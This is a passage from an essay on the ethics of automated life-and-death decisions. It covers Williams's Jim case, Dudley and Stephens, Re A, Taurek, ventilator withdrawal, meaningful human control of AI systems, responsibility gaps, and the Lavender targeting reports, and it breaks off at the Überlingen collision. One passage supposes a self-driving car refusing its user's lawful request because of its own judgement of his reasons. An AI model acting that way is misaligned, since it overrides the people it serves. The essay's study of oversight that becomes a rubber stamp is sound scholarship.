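Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Williams thinks they would find it obvious that Jim should shoot. He suspects that they are right about what Jim should do, but he denies that it's obvious and objects to their reasoning. On their view, Jim is as responsible for deaths he fails to prevent as for deaths he causes. Williams calls this negative responsibility and objects that it ignores Pedro's part in the killings. If Jim refuses, Pedro will kill twenty people because of his own and his captain's plans, and Jim won't have made him do it. Williams says that if the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying.

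Williams's other objection concerns integrity, by which he means the connection between what a person does and the convictions he has built his life around. Suppose Jim has always been deeply opposed to killing. A utilitarian would tell him to treat this commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and to set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that killing would produce more satisfaction overall. The captain could then determine what Jim ought to do just by threatening enough people.

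Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can reply that Jim would be letting nineteen people die to avoid killing anyone himself. Williams accepts that the captives have no interest in Jim's integrity. But he thinks calling Jim squeamish begs the question, because it treats his horror as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against their lives. To Jim, the horror expresses a belief that shooting would be wrong, and he needs to know whether that belief is true. This is a fair answer to the charge of squeamishness, but it gives little support for refusing, because the nineteen lives and the captives' pleas are strong evidence that shooting wouldn't be wrong.

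A common view is that Jim should shoot but would be right to feel terrible about it. Williams points out that a strict utilitarian must regard such feelings as irrational if they come from the thought of having done wrong, since Jim did the right thing. A more relaxed utilitarian might say that horror at killing is useful because it prevents many ordinary murders. Williams later gave the name "agent-regret" to what a lorry driver feels when he runs over a child through no fault of his own, which is different from a bystander's sadness. Jim could feel something like this about the man he shot without believing that he had made the wrong choice, and we would think less of him if he were cheerful afterwards.

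The case also shows that one argument for shooting can hold when the other fails. Suppose Jim is 90% sure that the captain is bluffing and will free everybody if Jim refuses, but trusts the captain to keep his word if Jim shoots. Refusing then leads to two deaths on average (10% of 20), and shooting leads to one. Shooting still saves more people on average, but Jim could no longer say that his victim was going to die anyway, because the man would probably have lived.

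Williams's point about Pedro is less useful to the doctor. B is dying of an illness, so no one else's plans come between the doctor's decision and B's death. If she refuses to disconnect A, she can't say that somebody else killed B. She would have to rely on the distinction between killing and letting die, which Williams considers important but too unclear to settle very hard cases.

He also admits that philosophers' examples arbitrarily restrict the available courses of action. Hospital staff, unlike a philosopher who stipulates that Jim has only two options, have to check whether there are others.

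### Three courts

In July 1884, four English sailors were adrift in an open boat after losing their yacht in a storm. After about twenty days, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was 17 and the weakest of the four. They and the fourth sailor, Brooks, ate his body. A ship rescued the three men four days later, according to Quimbee's *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, a guide for law students. The jury found that they would probably have died without eating Parker, and that he would probably have died before them.

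In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the England and Wales High Court held that the killing was murder and that necessity was no defence. Lord Coleridge, giving the judgment, asked who was to judge such necessity and how anyone could measure the comparative value of lives. The sailors' principle would let the person who stood to benefit decide when killing was necessary. The sailors had chosen the youngest and least able to resist, though killing him was no more necessary than killing one of the men.

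Coleridge also argued that a ship might have come the next day or not at all, and that the killing would have been pointless either way. This overlooks that the ship came late enough for the food to matter, but the men couldn't have known that when they killed Parker. The finding that he was likely to die first doesn't help them much either, because if he was about to die, they could have waited and eaten his body without killing anybody. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown commuted their sentences to six months in prison.

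The German case concerned a law of January 2005 that allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if somebody intended to use it to destroy human lives and nothing else would stop it. Nobody had used this power when the Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The court held that the constitution didn't allow the federal government to use military weapons in this way. It also held that a state that shot down innocent passengers would violate their human dignity by treating them as mere objects in an operation to save other people.

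Supporters of the law had argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The court answered that everyone's life and dignity have the same protection, however long they have left to live. It also rejected the suggestion that people who board a plane consent to being shot down if someone hijacks it, calling this "an entirely preposterous fiction".

The court then doubted whether anyone could know in time that the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told it that fighter pilots can't safely get close to a suspicious aircraft, that they get only vague information even in ideal weather, and that people can usually only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. The order to shoot might therefore come too early. A cabin crew organisation added that messages from the cabin reach the ground only through the cockpit, while the situation on board can change within seconds. The passengers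 might also save themselves or make the order unnecessary. In 2003, an armed man had circled over Frankfurt in a small plane and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. He landed without a struggle after getting the phone call he had demanded.

Better predictions would resolve these doubts, but not the objection based on dignity. Even if a machine could prove that the passengers had only four minutes to live, the state would still be killing innocent people to save others. The court saw no such objection to shooting down a plane carrying only attackers, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning away.

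An obvious objection is that people on the ground have dignity too. The court accepted that the state has a duty to protect them, but only by means that the constitution allows. In effect, it treated the duty not to kill as stricter than the duty to rescue. It's also debatable whether the state would be using the passengers as a means, because shooting down the plane would work just as well if it carried no passengers. Dudley and Stephens, by contrast, needed Parker's body, so philosophers who think it is worse to use someone's death than to cause it as a foreseen side effect would regard their act as worse.

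In *A (Children)* (2000), usually known as *Re A*, the Court of Appeal reached a different result. The case concerned newborn conjoined twins whom the judges called Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs couldn't keep her alive, and she survived only on blood from Jodie, supplied through a shared artery. The strain would make Jodie's heart fail, killing both twins within three to six months or perhaps a little longer. Separating them would give Jodie a good chance of a worthwhile life but kill Mary within minutes. Their parents, devout Catholics, couldn't agree to kill one daughter even to save the other.

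The court allowed the operation on the ground of necessity. CASCAIDr's *Re A (conjoined twins)* (2017), a summary by a legal advice charity, reports that the court said it had to choose the lesser of two evils. Surgeons separated the twins in November 2000. Mary died and Jodie survived.

Mary's case differs from those of the cabin boy and the passengers in two ways. Nobody had to select Mary, because no operation could have saved her by sacrificing Jodie, whereas the sailors could have killed any of the four. Lord Justice Brooke thought this removed Coleridge's worry about who should choose. Mary's dependence on Jodie was also killing Jodie, and Lord Justice Ward compared the operation to self-defence. The cabin boy had threatened nobody, and neither would passengers on a hijacked plane.

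The judges in *Re A* also had much better evidence than a defence minister would have. Doctors had examined the twins for weeks, and the law report, *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), lists five days of hearings. Mary had her own representative, Laurence Oates, the Official Solicitor, who acted for people unable to conduct their own cases. In *The court's role in life and death decisions*, he recalls that a commentator compared her position to being on death row.

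The English and German rulings don't directly contradict each other. The Court of Appeal permitted one operation on unusual facts, while the German court considered a general power to kill in future emergencies. The German court expressly left open how criminal law should treat somebody who ordered such a killing anyway.

The ventilator case differs from *Re A* in most of these respects. A isn't making B ill, the software selected A because he is the weaker patient, and the doctor has 15 minutes and no one to argue on A's behalf. If the hospital follows the software's recommendation every time, its power is also closer to the general power in the German law than to permission for a single operation. Wheeler (2019), in *Separating conjoined twins*, a note from a hospital's department of clinical law, doubts that even surgeons could still rely on *Re A* if they had to sacrifice one twin for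 the other.

### Should the numbers count?

The American philosopher John Taurek rejected the view, held by most people, that it's worse for five people to die than for one. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines having a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, and five others need a fifth each. If he had no special reason to favour any of them, he would toss a coin, giving each of the six a 50% chance. He would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

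Taurek's central question is "worse for whom?" If the one person, David, owns the drug, Taurek thinks he may keep it. He thinks it would be absurd to tell David that his death would be better than the deaths of five strangers, because it wouldn't be better for David. Each of the five would lose his own life, which is no greater a loss than David's, and nobody suffers five deaths. Similarly, Taurek says, many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. He argues that if David does no wrong by saving himself, a third party does no wrong by saving him either.

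In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) questions the last step. David might be allowed to put his own life first because it is his, but a stranger with the drug doesn't have that reason. Parfit also thinks that five lives count for more than one because everyone's life has equal weight. This seems right. Taurek's coin saves three of the six people on average, while giving the drug to the five saves five.

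Other critics reject Taurek's view but keep part of it. Sanders's *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (1988) objects to Taurek's claim that we may consider only what people lose, never the loss of the people themselves. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts that fairness might justify a coin toss between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001, but not when the difference is large. Cohen's *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) argues that ignoring the numbers leads to inconsistent choices.

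Someone who agrees with Taurek can still think that Jim should shoot. The captive Jim shoots would die either way, so Jim doesn't have to add up anybody's losses to see that nineteen people gain and nobody loses. The claim that someone is doomed may be so attractive because it seems to let us avoid the question of whether one person's life can be worth giving up for other people's.

Taurek also makes an exception that matters for hospitals. He imagines a Coast Guard captain who can rescue either a large group or a small group on an island, but not both. The ship belongs to everyone on the island, and before the emergency they could all have agreed to a policy of saving the larger group, since none of them knew which group they would be in. The captain should follow that policy because it gave each of them the best chance of being rescued.

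A hospital's ventilator is a similar shared resource. A person who is equally likely to end up as A or B has a 2% chance of surviving if A keeps the ventilator and a 30% chance if it goes to B, so she would choose the policy of giving it to B. But Taurek points out that people who already live at the thinly populated end of the island would have no such reason to agree. Patients with chronic lung disease might likewise know that they are much more likely to be A. It also matters whether anybody asked the patients, because the German court's objection to imaginary consent applies to them as much as to passengers.

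### Killing, withdrawing and not starting

A policy about who gets a ventilator doesn't settle whether a doctor may take it away from someone already using it. To let B have the ventilator, she could give A a lethal injection, disconnect him, or not connect him in the first place. Almost everyone would say she may not inject him. Not connecting him would be a normal way of dealing with a shortage. Disconnecting him is harder to classify, because she acts, but he dies of his disease.

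English law often treats stopping medical treatment as an omission. In the 1993 case of Tony Bland, who had been in a persistent vegetative state since the Hillsborough stadium disaster, the House of Lords allowed doctors to stop feeding him through a tube. The judges in *Re A* couldn't rely on this reasoning, because cutting into Mary's body was plainly an act.

The same physical act can either kill a patient or let him die. If A's nephew crept onto the ward and switched off A's ventilator to inherit his money, he would be killing A, but a doctor who pressed the same switch might only be letting A die. The philosopher Jeff McMahan explains such cases partly by who is providing the help. A doctor who stops treatment she is providing can be letting the patient die, but an outsider who interferes with it is killing him.

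Bland's case gives the doctor less support than it might seem. The judges allowed his doctors to stop treatment because it was no longer doing him any good. If A has a real chance of recovery, the ventilator is doing her a great deal of good, and the doctor would be taking it away for somebody else's benefit.

Many doctors and ethicists nonetheless see no moral difference between withdrawing a treatment and not starting it. The British Medical Association took this position in its guidance for the 2020 pandemic. If A and B had arrived together, few people would have given the ventilator to the patient with a 4% chance, and it's hard to see why arriving an hour earlier should make so much difference. A rule against withdrawing treatment might also make doctors reluctant to try it on patients whose chances were unclear.

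On the other hand, A has come to depend on the treatment, and the hospital has accepted responsibility for him. Patients could hardly trust a ward where anyone might lose a ventilator to the next arrival. A seems to have some claim to keep the ventilator, but not one that outweighs every difference between his chances and B's.

### A's chances at 0%, 4% and 40%

Imagine 100 wards, each with a patient like A and a patient like B. Assume premise 3 is true, so whichever patient goes without the ventilator dies.

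| A's chance on the ventilator | Survivors if A keeps it | Survivors if B gets it | Patients like A who die because of the switch, but would have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 4% | 4 | 60 | 4 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Giving the ventilator to B saves the most people in every row, but the doomed-anyway argument applies only in the first.

If A has a 0% chance of survival, the doctor has a strong case for disconnecting him. The ventilator can't save A, so there may be little reason to continue even for his own sake. But A could still lose time that matters to him. If his daughter is five minutes away, the doctor might be able to wait for her and still connect B within 15 minutes.

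She would need very good evidence that A's chance of survival is zero, though. If 50 patients like A stayed on ventilators and their true survival rate were 4%, there would still be about a 13% chance that all of them died.

If A has a 4% chance of surviving with the ventilator, switching saves 15 patients for each one it kills. That is a strong reason to switch, especially if the hospital told patients about the policy in advance. Tossing a coin would leave only 32 survivors. Giving A and B equal chances of survival, rather than equal chances of getting the ventilator, would be even worse, because the doctor would have to give A the ventilator 15 times out of 16 and each patient would have only a 3.75% chance of survival.

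But at 4% the doctor can't tell A's family that he was going to die anyway. Four of the 100 patients like him would have lived, and she will never find out whether he was one of them. She can say that she disconnected A because B had a much better chance. Like Jim, she could believe that she chose correctly and still regret what she did to A. If she believed that A was doomed, she could easily overlook what she had done to him.

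At 40%, two patients die for every three that the switch saves. If both had arrived together, B's better chance would be a good reason to treat her first, but it's a much weaker reason to disconnect somebody who may well recover. The doctor may not know which row applies, because 4% and 40% could both describe A, depending on whether the developers counted patients whose doctors had withdrawn support.

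A policy of always switching the ventilator to the patient with the better chance would also make the survival estimates unreliable. B has a 60% chance only if she keeps the ventilator for as long as she needs it. If a patient with an 80% chance arrives tomorrow, the same policy would take it from B, and A would have died without saving anyone.

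## What makes human control meaningful?

Meaningful human control is enough control for a system's actions to respond to human reasons and for a person to be responsible for them. A hospital that uses software to decide who keeps a ventilator will probably reassure patients that a doctor approves every withdrawal, but her approval means little if she has only two buttons to choose from, 15 minutes to decide and a survival estimate she can't check. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a campaign about weapons, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers still disagree about what "meaningful" requires.

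### From campaign phrase to theory

In March 2013, a British minister promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, thought the promise was too vague. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed to a 2011 Ministry of Defence document about unmanned aircraft that look for targets and report them to a supervisor. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal. A minister could still call this human control, because a person would have set the limits of the mission.

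Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements:

- **Information:** the operator knows what is in the target area, why the system suggested this target, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there.
- **Action:** an attack begins only when a person does something to begin it.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

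Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used similar language that year. He told the UN Human Rights Council that people should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*.

A human in the loop doesn't guarantee meaningful control. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives the example of an operator who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and has no other information. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, base the requirement for meaningful human control on two premises. One is that pressing a button in this way isn't enough, and the other is that most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control.

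The phrase soon reached diplomats discussing a weapons treaty, but many people dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that this left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. The difference matters for sensor-fused weapons, which Article 36 discusses. A commander fires one at an area she has chosen, and it strikes the first object that matches its settings, such as the heat of a vehicle's engine. She controls the area but not which vehicle the weapon hits, so it could hit a school bus. If the area is small and the weapon searches it only briefly, she may know that there is no bus, but she can know less as the area and search time increase.

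### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory. They began with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility for ordinary actions. In this account, a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires that the process leading to her action is her own and that it responds to reasons, which means that in a good range of situations she would recognise a strong reason to act differently and would act on it.

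A man with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who would be easy to rescue, know that he should help, and still be unable to leave the house. He lacks guidance control because he can't act on the reason he recognises. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but through a process that someone else put there. By contrast, a woman who settles an important question by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result, because she chose to rely on it and knew that other people would judge her for the outcome.

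Guidance control doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, Jones has guidance control because his own reasoning produced his decision and Black never intervened.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, so the "system" they want people to control includes the software, its designers and users, and the rules and surroundings in which they work. They adapt two conditions from Fischer and Ravizza: the process must respond to reasons, which they call tracking, and it must be the person's own, which they call tracing.

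### Tracking

A system satisfies tracking if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose an officer uses a sensor to find out whether there are children near a target. The sensor tracks their presence if it would report children if they were there and wouldn't if they weren't, which requires more than one correct reading.

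A system can give correct answers for a long time without tracking what it should. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The hospital's software may have a similar fault. If doctors withdrew support from most of the patients behind A's 4% figure, the software may have learned to predict when doctors give up rather than when patients can't recover. If doctors usually withdraw support from patients who look like A on paper, his figure would be no higher even if he would recover with another week of treatment.

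The two buttons fail the test more obviously, because the screen would look the same whether the operating theatre's ventilator was free, in use or broken. It would also look the same if A had accepted intensive care only because the hospital promised not to withdraw it for another patient.

But the screen is only one part of the system. If the doctor has time to phone the operating theatre and the authority to use any ventilator she finds, the ward can respond to a free ventilator even though the software can't. The hospital could also keep a spare machine on every ward so the choice arose less often. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest something like this for self-driving cars. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if cyclists had a separate lane.

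### Tracing

Tracing requires at least one person among those who design, deploy or use the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case that fails this condition because nobody understands both. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

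The same thing could easily happen on the ward. The developers know the 4% figure is based partly on patients whose doctors withdrew support, but they regard decisions about patients as the doctor's business. The doctor knows she will have to answer to A's family, but she thinks 4% is his chance if treatment continues. The hospital could solve this by teaching her where the figure comes from. It could also appoint a head of intensive care who understands this and accepts responsibility for how the ward uses the figure.

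A person can be responsible for a harm without being in control when it happens. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when she hits somebody, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot should likewise check before a flight, or have somebody check for him, whether the plane's automatic systems will let him do what he may need to do. For the doctor, this would mean finding out in advance whether the software accounts for the operating theatre's machine and whether she can add an option. If the designers made it impossible to find this out, they are responsible. In the case of Jim and the captives, Frances Kamm similarly traces responsibility for the threat to the captain who created it.

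### Is a person at the button necessary?

On this theory, having a person at the button is neither sufficient nor necessary for meaningful control. It isn't sufficient because an operator who fires whenever a light comes on doesn't have meaningful control. The claim that it isn't necessary is more controversial, because it conflicts with the advocacy group Article 36's requirement that a person start each attack, and with the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that somebody must make the decision close to the time of the attack.

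Mark Roorda argues that commanders can control an autonomous weapon by following NATO's existing targeting procedures before they launch it. They would then use it only where it will behave as they intend, and would clearly be to blame if they used it anywhere else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because requiring a commander to understand the weapon and its surroundings doesn't ensure that she does. She would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could take it over and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

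The theory seems right to count control exercised in advance, because otherwise nobody could have meaningful control over an implanted defibrillator. But that doesn't justify leaving out a doctor who has 15 minutes to decide.

### Whose reasons count?

The requirement that a system respond to human reasons can mean two different things. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that move somebody to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. If you wrongly believe that it will rain, you have a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Engineers and philosophers who apply the theory often write as if a system should follow its users' intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because Fischer and Ravizza's account depends on normative reasons. A drug addict responds readily to his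 craving but cannot respond to his good reasons for stopping.

Suppose the doctor believes every nurse is busy, but one is free. Software that followed her motivating reasons would leave hand ventilation off the screen, while software that followed the normative reasons would show it, because a nurse is available to do it.

Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that a self-driving car that responded only to good reasons might refuse to take a gambling addict to the casino where he plans to gamble his child's college fund. The plan is terrible, but it isn't clear that the car should refuse. Patients likewise sometimes turn down a ventilator for reasons their doctors think are poor. Veluwenkamp could answer that a patient's refusal is itself a good reason not to ventilate him, whatever his reasons for refusing.

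Veluwenkamp also raises a deeper problem for supporters of the theory who hope that tracking will help to identify who is responsible, namely the people whose reasons the system follows. Utilitarians think that everyone has the same moral reasons. On this view, if B's chance of survival is a reason to give her the ventilator, it is a reason for the doctor, the developers and the hospital's director alike, so a system that responds to it isn't following any one person's reasons. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine responsibility. This seems sensible, because people can be responsible for systems that ignore good reasons. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon against a town is fully responsible.

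Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have tried to make tracking easier for engineers to apply. They arrange reasons on a scale from proximal ones, such as a driver's intention to steer right, to distal ones, such as her plan to get home safely or the traffic laws. A car could then follow two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one.
2. Of the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

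In their example, a driver called Lucy wants to take the wheel, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control because her wish to drive conflicts with a more distal reason concerned with safety.

If hospital policy were to check for alternatives first, these rules could disable the "withdraw" button on the ward until somebody had phoned the operating theatre. They help less when two general principles conflict. "Save as many people as possible" and "never take treatment from a patient who may recover" are both distant from the act of pressing the button, and a reason's distance from an action doesn't show how important it is. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should follow.

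### When reasons don't settle the choice

Kozlovski argues that people may agree on all the relevant reasons and still find that neither option is better and that the two aren't equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal. If they were equal, an extra £100 a year from law would make it the better choice, and it normally wouldn't.

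The ventilator case could be like this if A has a 40% chance of survival and B has a 60% chance, but A is already on the machine and has some claim to keep it. You might think these considerations leave the matter open. If they were exactly balanced, raising B's chance to 61% would settle the question in her favour. It's hard to believe that one percentage point could do that, and if it can't, a more precise estimate of her chance won't necessarily settle the question either.

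Software can always produce an answer by giving each reason a numerical weight, but somebody has to invent the weights. Kozlovski imagines a program that calculates the ideal response to a mutiny by scoring justice, deterrence and reconciliation, and finds the idea absurd. In a more realistic example, a system recommends one patient over another for an organ transplant and cites a single factor, such as the patient's age. The doctor can't defend the choice by citing that factor alone, because other factors favoured the other patient. She would need to know how the system weighed the factors against each other.

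Designers could make software withhold its recommendation in such cases, but people might find the software of little use if these cases are common. Ruth Chang thinks that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can commit herself to one option and so create a reason to choose it. That makes sense for the clarinettist, who is deciding what sort of life to lead. It works less well on the ward, because A has no obvious reason to accept the doctor's commitment to B and might prefer a lottery.

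### Responsibility gaps

Tracing is partly meant to prevent responsibility gaps, which are cases where an automated system causes harm and we can't fairly hold anyone responsible. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker and operator may both be unable to predict and control it, so it seems unjust to blame them.

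Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, such as killing soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong people, the commanding officer couldn't control which target it chose, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons. Veluwenkamp adds that whether anyone is responsible is a separate worry from whether we can find out who. If one of 40 developers carelessly mislabelled the hospital's records, somebody is responsible, but A's family may never learn who it was.

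Several philosophers deny that the gaps exist. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare weapons to bridges, which engineers build to an agreed safety standard. If a bridge collapses because it fell short of the standard, the engineer or the inspector is to blame. If it met a reasonable standard and collapsed in a freak storm, perhaps nobody is, but we don't usually think this makes it wrong to build bridges. Daniel Tigard argues that some of our ways of holding people responsible remain available even when nobody foresaw or controlled the harm.

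The comparison with bridges is persuasive if there is a standard and people can tell whether a product meets it. Everyone notices when a bridge falls down. But if the hospital's software is wrong about A and the doctor disconnects him, he dies as predicted and nobody notices the error. The hospital could therefore have a clear standard without knowing that its software doesn't meet it.

A person who follows an AI's recommendation can lack more than one kind of responsibility for the result. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a manager who follows an accredited hiring system's instruction to reject a job applicant, unaware that the system is biased against Black women. He isn't accountable, in the sense of deserving blame, because he had good reason to trust the system. He isn't answerable either, since he can't explain why it rejected her. The decision also doesn't express his values, so it isn't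 attributable to him. A doctor who follows a survival estimate she can't question is in much the same position. An explanation of the estimate would help her, but the person at the hospital who approved the software may have been able to ask for the evidence.

### Oversight as a cover

A hospital can require a doctor's signature so that there is always someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with little control over a system can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the system and the company behind it.

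One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators couldn't tell from it whether the valve had closed.

Operators can also deserve some of the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Kozlovski notes that people have asked whether to hold the designers, the safety driver, the legislators or Uber responsible. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its drivers and keep them alert.

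Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. He also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can always point to the human in charge. The bail study supports the first finding, since 90% of its judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for a decision, and that their proposed form of oversight works, before they use it. By that standard, the hospital couldn't call its doctors a safeguard until it had tested whether they catch bad recommendations during a countdown.

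The test would depend on what the doctors are there to do. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) point out that laws often require a human in the loop without specifying the person's role, and that different roles need different conditions. For the doctor, some of these might be:

| Role | What she would need |
|---|---|
| Correcting the software's mistakes | Time, independent information and the power to change the options |
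| Taking over if the software fails | Regular practice at deciding without it |
| Justifying the decision to A's family | The reasons behind the recommendation |
| Protecting A's dignity | Time to consider him as a person |
| Slowing the process down | The power to delay |
| Taking the blame | A signature |

A hospital that provides only for the last role could still truthfully claim to have a human in the loop.

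### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. At one stage, the system had reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. The army approved its widespread use after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. One officer, who described himself as no more than "a stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man.

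The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since a rule may require an examination that officers don't have time to carry out.

If the officers' account is accurate, and the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The officer's approval therefore didn't depend on the most important fact, which was whether the target was a fighter.

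Jovchevski and colleagues point out that people with no time to check aren't biased, so they see this as misuse of the system rather than automation bias. Training officers to be more sceptical would therefore have achieved little. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but at an hour each it would take 37,000 hours, or more than 18 people working full-time for a year. Whoever set the pace had effectively decided that officers wouldn't check the names properly.

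That doesn't entirely excuse the officers. If a wrongful killing is ten times as bad as a wrongful sparing, refusing is the better choice once the chance of error exceeds 9%, and the chance here was 10%. An officer who knew the error rate and couldn't check the individual case therefore had a reason to refuse every target, even without counting the relatives who might die in the same strike.

There may be no responsibility gap. Commanders who knew Lavender's error rate and approved the pace would have understood what the system could do. If they also understood that they were responsible for it, they met the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while its controllers pursue bad aims, so Lavender might qualify on their theory. On Veluwenkamp's reading, it would fail the tracking condition, because a man's civilian status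 is a reason not to kill him, whatever his attackers want. Either way, blaming only the officer who had 20 seconds to decide would make him a moral crumple zone.

### Bearing the weight of the decision

Many people would object to a machine deciding whom to kill even if it rarely made mistakes and its commanders took full responsibility. Asaro argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified, much as a trial requires a human judge. Heyns thought that somebody has to grasp what is lost when each person dies, and that a machine treats its target as data and leaves that person nobody to ask for mercy.

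Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes a similar argument about doctors and judges. It relies on recognition respect, the respect we owe people simply because they are human moral agents. Someone who faces life in prison, or the loss of life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what that decision means for his life and accepts it as her own. Reading out a program's verdict isn't enough, even if human experts would have reached the same one. Susienka also thinks people who hand over such decisions degrade their own dignity, because they gradually lose the capacity to take responsibility. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence herself may start to wonder whether the law is just. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

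She distinguishes her cases from weapons and self-driving cars, which often leave people too little time to take back control. The ventilator case falls in between, because A is the doctor's patient but she has only 15 minutes.

Like Allport, Susienka objects that statistics don't describe the individual. She goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about one case from probability, but A can fairly demand that somebody consider whether he differs from the patients in the records.

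The most serious reply is that our duty to potential victims is to minimise wrongful deaths. A mother whose son died because of a doctor's mistake may find little comfort in knowing the doctor agonised over the decision. In the earlier targeting example, 1,000 more civilians would die if the operator alone made the decision than if the system did, and those civilians have dignity too.

Sometimes it's possible to respect both concerns. In that example, requiring the operator and the system to agree before killing gives a person a say and prevents most of the wrongful deaths. But this works only if the operator forms her own judgement, which an officer with 20 seconds can't do, and if there is a safer choice when she and the system disagree. The doctor has no such choice if she can't ventilate both patients, because keeping A on the machine may kill B, who deserves recognition as much as A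 does.

The reply is weaker when the reasons don't settle the choice, because the machine's answer is then no better than the doctor's. At 40%, she might reasonably decide for herself, or hold a lottery and take responsibility for it. At 4%, though, B has a strong interest in the doctor taking a reliable estimate seriously. She can do so and still give A what Susienka thinks he deserves, by checking what the software has left out, making the decision herself and telling A's family that she made it.

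## How should the final say be divided and the choice presented?

In an emergency, some aircraft computers instruct the crew but leave them the final say, while others take over the controls. Both arrangements have saved lives in some cases and failed in others.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb. TCAS units on converging aircraft coordinate their instructions, so the 757's unit issued an instruction to descend, which its pilots followed.

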